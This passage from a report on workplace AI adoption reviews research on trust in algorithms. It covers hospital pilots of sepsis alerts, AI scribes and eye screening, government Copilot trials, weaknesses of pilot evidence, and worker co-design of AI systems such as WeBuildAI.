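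A pilot without errors may also discourage workers from checking the AI's advice. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that people who have always found an assistant right can sensibly copy its answers, while people who have seen an automated aid err check its advice more. The paper suggests that people whose assistant never makes a mistake may therefore get less practice in forming their own judgements. The theory still needs testing, but it fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which a run of good advice, with feedback, left students more likely to accept a bad argument. Managers could show staff some of the system's known mistakes during training rather than wait for one to occur.

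### What people learn by using a system

Practice with feedback can make people use an algorithm more. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 143 German students forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall, and paid them 50 cents per correct forecast. Each time, students could make the forecast themselves or leave it to a computer they knew was right 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. After every round, they saw what the price had done, how much they had earned and how well they would have done by always using the computer.

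Students chose the computer 25.2% of the time in the first five rounds and 51.1% in the last five. Nearly all of the rise came in the first 20 rounds, and after that students still turned down the computer, the better forecaster, about half the time. Hidden workings can't explain their reluctance, because they knew the formula for the price, apart from its random part, and could have worked out the computer's forecasts with a calculator. Only five of them consistently did so.

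The students came to use the computer more even though they could expect it to be wrong in about 12 of the 40 rounds. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, seeing a model's errors made people less willing to use it. The students probably differed because they knew the computer's success rate from the start and so expected errors. They also faced the same choice 40 times and saw what they lost by refusing its advice. An employer could copy both conditions by telling staff the expected error rate before a pilot and reporting how the system's advice compared with their own decisions. However, the experiment had no group that practised without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. Workers also often have useful information that a system lacks, whereas the students had none and could only gain by relying on the computer more.

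People can also learn how good an algorithm is without explicit feedback. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025) had participants recommend jokes to customers in a simulated service, with or without an algorithm's suggestions. People were more willing to use the suggestions when the algorithm was better. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes this as "learning by using", in which workers judge an algorithm's quality through repeated use. It probably works best when workers can judge the output directly, as most people can with a joke but a nurse can't with a risk score.

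Participants also used the algorithm more when customers arrived faster. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found in *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the research, that this effect grew over time because people who served more customers gained more experience of the algorithm. Staff on a busy ward might therefore come to rely on a system sooner than staff on a quiet one, though they also have less time to check it. Describing the algorithm's benefits also increased reliance, but a manager could describe a poor algorithm just as favourably.

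The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that, in a study of about 400 people, having an algorithm did not always make them faster. The gains depended on how quickly they adopted its suggestions. Someone who considers each suggestion but still makes the decision themselves has only added a step. An employer who measures speed in the first weeks of a pilot may therefore reject a system that would save time later.

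How people respond to experience with an algorithm also depends on whether they expect it to improve. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, ran five studies with 1,167 participants, who could take an algorithm's advice on financial or health questions. People used it more when it was labelled a learning algorithm. Once its accuracy had improved past a certain point, use also rose more with the label than without it. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people think humans learn from mistakes better than models do. But the label is accurate only if somebody updates the system. Many workplace systems stay fixed between updates, and a nurse who believes hers is learning from its errors may forgive an error that it will keep making.

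Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that prior experience lowered trust in decision aids and that letting people customise an aid made no significant difference. Their conference abstract omits the number of participants and the size of the effect, so it is weak evidence. It also omits how well the aids performed, so the loss of trust may have been justified.

### Why some users may never learn

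People learn about a system from experience only if they find out whether it was right, and their own decisions can prevent them from finding out. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan (2023) analysed this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their example, a machine recommends whether to perform a biopsy, but the doctor decides, and she finds out whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy.

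| Machine recommends | Doctor decides | Does she find out whether the machine was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | No |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | No |

Suppose the machine is better than the doctor, but the first few biopsies it recommends happen to find nothing. She begins to doubt it, and overrules it when she sees little cause for concern. Without a biopsy, she gets no result to show whether the machine detected something she missed. She won't order one just to test the machine, because too much is at stake for the patient.

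De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor in this position may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. She may also remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. A professional who keeps overruling a good system may therefore have no particular dislike of machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains. More months of the same kind of use would not necessarily change her mind.

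This result is theoretical, and real doctors get some evidence that the model leaves out. For example, a patient with a missed cancer may come back with symptoms. The problem also takes different forms in different jobs. Staff using CHARTwatch see whether a patient deteriorates even if they ignore the alert. They are more likely to be misled when they act on the alert, because good care may prevent the deterioration it predicted.

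Silent trials have the same gap when the outcome depends on what staff decide. In the kidney study, Kwong and colleagues counted a prediction of surgery as correct if the child had an operation. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. If a surgeon wrongly decided against operating, the trial would count the model's correct prediction as an error.

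Employers can collect results that daily work doesn't provide. Where mistakes do little harm, such as in some stock ordering, a firm could follow the software's advice in a random tenth of the cases where it differs from the planner's, and compare the results with those of the planner's own choices. A hospital can't order biopsies at random, but it can follow up patients who didn't have one and tell their doctors which of them later developed cancer.

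## What workplace pilots have shown

Some of the most detailed workplace evidence comes from hospitals, which record how staff respond to each alert. Two early-warning systems for sepsis are especially informative because staff came to use them without understanding how they worked.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, starting with a six-month pilot. The system uses a neural network to update each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Specialist nurses elsewhere in the hospital watch the results on a tablet, read the charts of patients at high risk and phone the emergency doctor, who decides what to do. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak,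 Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hospital's clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. Sepsis has many causes but the treatment is much the same, so they saw little need for explanations of the model's predictions.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Both groups said they knew too little to judge the model. The nurses trusted it anyway, and more so as they saw its predictions come true. The doctors trusted it less. They had seen false alarms, and one doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. The system was equally opaque to both groups, so opacity can't explain the difference in trust.

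The groups' different experiences of the system probably explain more. The nurses were trained in person and received figures on the programme's results, while the doctors heard about it in meetings and by email. Calls interrupted the doctors and often gave them no new information. One said that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures, which doctors request when they already suspect an infection. Several doctors asked to hear about patients they had missed and the system had caught, which would have shown them what the system could add to their own judgement.

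Opacity did cause some trouble when doctors asked the nurses why a patient who looked well was at high risk and the nurses couldn't tell them. But even doctors who doubted a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Four of the 15 people interviewed, three of them nurses, had helped develop Sepsis Watch, so the nurses' view may look more favorable than it otherwise would.

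Duke used the interviews to improve the system. For example, nurses no longer had to call about patients whom a doctor was already treating for sepsis. It is less clear how much patients benefited, because the evaluation listed in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* covers 32,003 patients but has no comparison group. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on data from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. According to STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), using it on live patients would mean rebuilding the data connections and deciding who should receive alerts and how to act on them. Duke spent more than two years on this kind of work before launching the system.

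The other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), sends alerts directly to doctors and other clinicians. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, and clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts, compared with typically 6–45% for earlier systems.

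This 89%, often called the adoption rate, measures whether clinicians responded to alerts, not whether they agreed with them. A doctor who responds that the patient doesn't have sepsis still counts as having adopted the system. Clinicians agreed with 38% of the alerts they assessed. The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how well clinicians told right alerts from wrong ones, using a later review of patients' records to decide who had sepsis.

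| Patients whose alert a clinician assessed | Number | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis according to the later review | About 7,600 | 71% |
| No sepsis according to the later review | About 20,600 | About 25% |

Clinicians were therefore selective, which is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a high response rate. They still dismissed alerts for about 2,200 patients who had sepsis by this standard. Dismissals were more common when a patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when a warning might help most. As with CHARTwatch, prompt treatment may have prevented some of the harm the review looked for. The records also don't show what clinicians would have decided without the alert.

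Clinicians who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to respond to the next one within three hours. Experience may have increased their trust, but clinicians who already liked such systems would also respond both times. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician quickly confirmed the alert, but a clinician who confirms sepsis is already convinced that the patient needs treatment. The 18% fall in deaths quoted for TREWS has the same weakness, because it compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they didn't.

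Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the five hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it just checked readings against fixed limits. They did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had seen how it behaved with different patients, colleagues recommended it, and they knew of studies that had tested it. TREWS could show which readings mattered most, but clinicians had little time to look.

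However, doctors at the bedside could usually see what a TREWS alert was about, because the developers had, at clinicians' request, made the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. This reduced the warning time somewhat. As with the heatmaps at the Siemens factory, people seem to have cared more about being able to check the output than about knowing how the system produced it.

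Staff don't always accept opaque sepsis alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of cases and raised so many false alarms that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between them to any single difference.

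TREWS has since spread at Cleveland Clinic, from two pilot hospitals to 13 hospitals by September 2025 (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). At one pilot site, it produced a tenth as many false alerts as the older tool and identified 46% more cases. Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, and the company's founder, Suchi Saria, co-wrote both papers by Henry and colleagues. Other users include Johns Hopkins, MemorialCare and the University of Rochester (MedCity News, 2026). Hospitals' decisions to buy TREWS reflect managers' confidence in it more than nurses' trust.

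### Eye screening in Thailand

An accurate system can also fail for reasons unrelated to trust. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on 11 clinics in Thailand that had begun using the company's AI to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The AI could give a result in minutes and had matched specialists' accuracy in tests on past images.

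In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received as too poor to assess. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, so many photographs were dim or blurred. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the picture was clear enough. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. At some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because they feared the patients would have to make an unnecessary journey.

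The nurses' reluctance was a reasonable response to the burden on patients, although it looks like algorithm aversion in usage figures. Explaining how the AI graded a photograph would not have improved the lighting. In a later study of 7,651 patients at Thai primary care sites, the system detected about 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for retina specialists. The model itself was therefore good, and the early pilot was useful mainly for exposing problems that tests on past images could not.

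### AI note-taking

AI scribes listen to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the medical note, which the clinician should then check. They have spread quickly, and two US health systems have tested them in randomised trials. Software logs record how often clinicians use them, so researchers don't have to rely on clinicians' memories.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial with 238 physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned them to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe. Physicians with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. Nabla users cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with physicians without a scribe (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while DAX users showed no clear change.

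These averages include the visits in which physicians didn't use the scribe. If Nabla saved no time in those visits, it must have cut writing time by about a third in the others. An employer who pays for a licence for everyone gets the smaller average saving, unless physicians use the scribe more often.

In a University of Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe in three waves, in random order (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). This let researchers compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it during the same weeks. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day (interval 15 to 26), after the researchers removed a few extreme values. Work outside normal hours did not clearly fall once they removed extreme values from that measure too.

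Reported rates of use depend heavily on whose work researchers count. Clinicians in Wisconsin used the scribe at a median rate of 71%, far more than those at UCLA, but to join the trial they had to be willing to use it, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week.

| Setting | Use of the scribe | Whose work counts |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | 29.5% and 33.5% of visits | Physicians randomly given either scribe |
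| Wisconsin trial | Median of 71% | 66 willing clinicians |
| Wisconsin, later rollout | 64.2% of suitable notes | 556 clinicians |
| US emergency department network | Fewer than 10% of notes | All 329 clinicians, about half of whom tried it |
| Spanish outpatient clinics | 2.7% of visits in the first month, 30.6% in the sixteenth | All visits |
| Cleveland Clinic, after a year | 70% of visits | Clinicians who had used it at least 50 times |

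The emergency department figures come from *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, and the Spanish ones from *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. In Spain, most of the growth came from new users, whose number rose from 45 to over 4,000, so the growth doesn't show that individual doctors used the scribe more as they gained experience. The Cleveland Clinic figure, from *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, leaves out anyone who tried the scribe a few times and gave up.

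The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe at five US health systems with 6,772 who did not, before and after the scribes arrived. Having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of about 10%, and with one extra visit every two weeks. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe.

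Mass General Brigham's summary of the study, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, reports that only 32% of users relied on the scribe for at least half of their visits. That percentage treats 452 people with unknown use as light users. Excluding them raises it to 43%. The heavier users saved about 27 minutes, but their work may have suited a scribe in the first place.

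Clinicians tend to report larger time savings than the logs show. In the pilot reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most said they saved hours a week, while the logs showed 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because all the clinicians were asked about work outside clinic hours, while the logs covered note-writing by the 45 of 79 who used the scribe most. But the heaviest users should have saved more time than the average clinician, which makes the gap harder to explain.

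A scribe may still make work more pleasant without saving much time. At UCLA, DAX users reported less exhaustion than the group without a scribe, although they spent about as long on their notes. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, doubts that such modest time savings can fully explain the falls in burnout other researchers have reported. Clinicians may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write one, or to talk to a patient without typing at the same time. But they knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for the tool may have influenced their answers.

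Relying on scribes appropriately would mean correcting the errors in their drafts, and high use doesn't show that clinicians do this. Physicians at UCLA said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that adoption is well ahead of the evidence on safety, and that researchers still need to compare patient outcomes with and without scribes.

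### Offices and factories

Governments have run some of the largest office pilots, mostly of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. The UK government gave it to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. The trial had no comparison group.

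The UK's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. Staff were mostly satisfied and reported saving time. The department also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. People using Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. These tests were small, but they contradicted what staff had said about saving time in Excel. The department found no firm evidence that the time people saved had made them more productive.

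The UK Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff with and without Copilot. Its estimate of the time saved, published in 2026, was 19 minutes a day, lower than the government-wide estimate. Using a comparison group removes some of the error, but the figure still depends on people's own estimates of how long their tasks take.

Australia's government ran a six-month trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024 with more than 7,600 staff from around 60 agencies. Of those surveyed, 69% said it made them faster and 61% said it improved the quality of their work, yet only about a third used it every day. People can sincerely praise a tool they seldom use, perhaps because they are thinking of the few tasks it does well, such as summarising a meeting.

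Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, ran a randomised experiment in which some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms received an AI office assistant. About 80% of those who received it used it. In the second half of the six-month experiment, these users spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work that people did.

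The experiment's figure of two hours a week is close to the 26 minutes a day (2 hours and 10 minutes a week) that UK civil servants reported, so self-reports are not always wildly wrong. But the experiment's figure covers only email, while the civil servants' covers all their work. Neither figure measures what employers gain. Workers may spend the time saved on email on better work, more email or longer breaks, and the business department's finding suggests that managers shouldn't assume it goes into better work.

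Industrial pilots have so far produced less evidence of this kind. The EU-funded project SEISMEC runs pilots of technology meant to put workers first. *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (Agnieszka, 2026) describes a proposal by University College Cork researchers that fairness, trust and understanding influence one another and together determine whether workers accept AI. The proposal is plausible, and the call-centre and hiring experiments fit parts of it, but the researchers have not yet tested it.

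### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Published accounts of pilots mostly describe success, but the most quoted statistic about pilots in 2025 was that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

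The 5% who supposedly succeeded are a share of organisations, not of pilots. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them, a success rate of 80%.

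| Type of tool | Organisations that piloted it | Organisations that put it into use | Success rate among those that piloted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a specific task | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General chatbot | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The task-specific tools counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An AI scribe that saves a doctor 16 minutes a day might not meet that standard, and neither might a sepsis alert, which would improve patients' survival rather than profit. Many of the organisations had also had little time to see a return.

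Critics pointed out that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that the report gave too little detail to check how the researchers had classified each case. The researchers called their figures only directionally accurate, since the data came from interviews instead of company accounts. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended adaptive, agent-like systems as the way to succeed. The claim is therefore poor evidence of how often pilots fail, and even weaker evidence of distrust, because a firm may drop a tool that its staff liked but that cost too much.

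A high failure rate wouldn't necessarily be bad, because a pilot is meant to test whether a system is worth using. If every pilot led to a full rollout, the tests would probably be too easy. An employer who stops after a cheap test avoids the larger cost of rolling out a system that isn't worth using.

### Weaknesses of pilot evidence

The most common problem with workplace pilots is that they rely on volunteers, who tend to be keener on a new tool than their colleagues. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a survey of people using a scribe in Europe, warns that its results reflect those who kept using it and may not apply to those who stopped. A manager who reads that users love a tool also needs to know how many people received it and what happened to those who don't use it.

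Many pilots only compare people before and after they start using a tool. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. There was no comparison group, so some of that fall could have happened anyway, because clinicians are most likely to volunteer for help with paperwork during an especially bad month, and the next month is usually better. In the pilot where the logs showed savings of 13.6 minutes a day, the spread of burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

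Thirty days is also short enough for novelty to affect the results. People may use a tool often because it is new, or rate it highly because they are pleased that somebody is trying to help. In the Wisconsin trial, the effects on burnout and fulfilment did not clearly vary over time, which is some evidence that enthusiasm did not fade quickly. Use also stayed high when the health system extended the scribe to 556 clinicians.

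Workers in a pilot usually get more help than later users do. TREWS's developers answered clinicians' questions and adjusted alerts to suit each unit, and Duke trained its nurses in person. A hospital that buys the same software without this support may get worse results, and would be wrong to conclude that its staff are more averse to algorithms.

Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can also update an AI scribe without telling the hospital, so nobody can guarantee that it works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Their team therefore checks measures of use and documentation over rolling two-week periods and investigates any sudden shift.

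Some pilots are never written up, which can make a tool look more effective than it is. Suppose that 40 clinics each try a tool that has no effect on burnout. With the usual statistical threshold, about one of them will find a significant improvement by chance. If that clinic publishes its result and the other 39 drop the tool without reporting theirs, the published evidence will consist of one success. Vendors and hospitals that have invested in a system have much more reason to announce good results than bad ones.

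Introducing a system in stages solves these problems only if the order is random. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) studied a 13-month staged rollout at Stanford, but physicians could choose whether to use the scribe, so users may have differed from non-users. Wisconsin's design costs little more, since most employers can't train everybody at once anyway. Many ordinary rollouts would become fair tests if employers chose the order of departments by lot.

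Of the pilots described here, only the UCLA and Wisconsin trials and the experiment by Dillon and colleagues assigned the tool at random. Their estimates of time savings broadly agree with those of the better non-randomised studies. Documentation time fell by about 10% in the five-system comparison, close to the 9.5% fall with Nabla at UCLA, though DAX's result shows that the choice of product matters. The randomised trials give less support to some clinicians' reports of saving hours a week on their notes, or to the idea that saved time leads to more output.

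The conclusions about trust in Sepsis Watch and TREWS come from interviews and alert records, not from a comparable trial. This evidence shows that staff can come to rely on a system they can't see inside, since many did, but it can't show how much of that reliance came from experience, colleagues' recommendations or having had a say in how the system worked.

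## How workers take part in designing an AI system

Co-design gives the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, a part in deciding what it does and how. Some of the clinicians who came to rely on sepsis alerts had helped to shape them, which was a form of co-design. Trade unions were pressing for this kind of influence decades before anyone suggested it as a way to make workers trust AI.

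### Origins in Scandinavia and Britain

In 1970, Scandinavian researchers and workers began working together to study the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories, as Stewart-Halevy describes in *News from Nowhere*. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that such projects were based on a commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that employees should have a say in running their workplace.

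The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1985. Newspapers were replacing manual typesetting with computers, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union wanted to steer the design of the new tools. An account by the German foundation Bauhaus Dessau describes how designers and future users acted out layout work with slide shows and mock-ups. Workers could show what they needed to see on the screen without knowing how to program.

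In Britain, Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School developed ETHICS, a method in which a group of staff examined what was wrong with their work, including what made it unsatisfying. They then chose new technology and a new way of organising the work, considering the two together. In the 1980s, Mumford used the method at Digital Equipment Corporation on XSEL, an early AI system that helped sales staff put together computer orders. Designing technology and work together is known as joint optimisation, and Howard and Schulte recommend it for AI at work today.

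### Degrees of involvement

"Involving staff" can mean anything from putting up a notice to giving staff a veto. The table compares these degrees of involvement, using the example of a hospital ward that is about to get an alert system.

| Degree | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Managers announce that alerts will start in March | Managers |
| Consultation | Nurses answer a survey about how many alerts they could handle | Managers, who may ignore the answers |
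| Joint design | Nurses and developers work out when the system should send an alert | Both, within limits that managers set |
| Right to refuse | Nurses' representatives can stop the system | Neither side alone |

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use a similar scale, from consulting people to letting them own the project, including how it makes decisions. They also describe "pseudo-participation", in which people only choose between options that others have drawn up.

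Knowing how much people are involved is of little use without knowing what they are deciding. For example, nurses could have complete control over the colour of an alert but none over what it predicts. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for newsrooms, therefore grades the depth of participation separately from its scope.

### Decisions that workers can influence

At least seven decisions about an AI system are open to influence, and workers often know something relevant that developers don't.

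| Decision | What nurses might know |
|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Help comes late because the ward is short of staff, which alerts won't fix |
| What it predicts | A warning of transfer to intensive care may come too late to be useful |
| Which data and labels it uses | Some patients needed intensive care but no bed was free |
| How to weigh its errors | How many false alerts a shift can absorb |
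| What the screen shows | Which readings they can check at the bedside |
| When staff may override it | Which patients, such as those in palliative care, need a different response |
| What management may do with the records | Nurses will follow bad alerts if overriding them counts against them |

The bed shortage matters because a model learns from the labels in its data. If the records count only transfers to intensive care as deterioration, the model will learn that patients who were left without a bed were safe, and a developer looking at the database would see nothing wrong.

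Weighing errors may look like a technical task, but it depends on a judgement that nurses can make. Suppose they consider missing one deteriorating patient as bad as making four unnecessary checks. For a patient whose risk is *p*, not sending an alert has an expected cost of 4*p*, and sending one has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should send an alert when

4*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.2

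If managers think a missed patient is as bad as nine unnecessary checks, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the ward gets more alerts. More patient data would improve the risk estimates, but wouldn't show which threshold is right.

A log of overridden alerts can help developers find the system's mistakes, but managers can also use it to find nurses who disobey. Staff might agree to record their reasons for overriding an alert if managers see only totals for the whole ward.

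The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) sets out a preliminary framework that covers an AI system from defining its purpose to retiring it. It recommends co-design at the start, with workers then helping to look for unsafe behaviour during the system's training and reporting errors during testing. If a firm retires its forecasting software after five years, it will need staff who still know how to forecast, or it will have to train some.

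### Where involvement is common and where it is rare

Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its outputs. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as which inputs it used or its decision threshold. Only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them reject AI as a solution.

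Most involvement was also brief. Only 18 of the 80 projects consulted the same people more than once, and three involved community members throughout. Project leaders chose the participants in 74. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, who blamed deadlines, budgets and priorities set from above. One said "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

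*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) examined 131 projects, mostly public, civic and humanitarian ones. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57). They seldom took part in training the model (16) or developing it (9).

The two studies agree that participants rarely get to shape the model, but seem to disagree about whether they shape its purpose. One reason is that Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which leaves out many weaker efforts. Helping to define a problem also gives participants less influence than being able to reject AI as the solution. Neither collection is a sample of ordinary workplaces, where involvement may well be rarer, since both leave out firms that consult nobody.

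In two of the hospital systems described earlier, staff influenced more than the design of the screen. Clinicians at St. Michael's helped decide how many false alerts CHARTwatch should give, and clinicians at Johns Hopkins changed the timing of TREWS alerts. Neither group needed to understand the model to do this. But St. Michael's kept CHARTwatch running after it exceeded the limit on false alerts that clinicians had asked for.

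### WeBuildAI: letting people's models vote

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, went further than most projects by letting participants determine how an algorithm ranked its options. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers decided which organisation should receive each donation, and volunteers drove it there. On a busy day, a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

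An algorithm could spread a charity's food more evenly, but people had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach those in greater need. Over a year, 23 participants, drawn from the charity's employees, volunteers, donors and staff of recipient organisations, helped make that decision.

Each participant first answered 40–50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight respects, including travel time, local poverty and how long they had waited since their last donation. Software then looked for weights that would reproduce the participant's answers:

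score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + …

If a volunteer usually chose the organisation in the poorer area even when it was further away, the software gave poverty a large weight. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. When the 15 who finished the process compared the two models, ten decided that the one learned from their answers better represented their views, and five chose their own rules. On new questions, the learned models matched participants' answers about 83% of the time and the written rules about 78%, averaged over the 14 people with results for both.

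The priorities people expressed depended partly on whether they wrote rules or compared particular organisations. One employee wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she compared organisations, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. Another participant kept his written rules, although they matched his answers less well, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

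For every donation, each person's model ranked all the possible recipients. The researchers combined these rankings using the Borda rule, a voting method that gives *m* − *k* points to the option ranked *k*th out of *m*. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave the charity's employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

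Suppose that a donation could go to a shelter, a food pantry or an after-school club, and that everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Club |

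The pantry gets 46 + 24 + 38 + 22 = 130 points, the shelter 103 and the club 67. The pantry wins with only 30% of first-choice votes because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 46%.

A dispatcher would see the top twelve organisations, with their scores and how each group had ranked them. The dispatcher would then make the final choice. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, assuming that each went to the top-ranked organisation.

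| Result | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality (0 = all receive the same, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This shows that the participants' algorithm could have done better than the dispatchers on these measures, but not that participation was the reason. The researchers did not compare the algorithm with one that developers had designed alone, which might also have spread donations more evenly. The test used past records, so it couldn't show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have delivered it.

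Voting power was also uneven. The charity's three employees had about 15 votes each, while each of the eight participants from recipient organisations had three. The people who would eat the food had no models of their own. The researchers represented them through the staff who served them, partly because the charity did not have their contact details.

Models of people's priorities also have more general weaknesses. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually ask people for their moral views only once, although people may answer differently when asked again. WeBuildAI partly avoided this by letting participants revise their models. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that rankings capture only part of what people need. In its example, San Francisco families ranked schools for an algorithm that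 assigned places, but a ranking gave them no way to say that the assignment system itself was wrong.

### Four ways that involvement might raise trust

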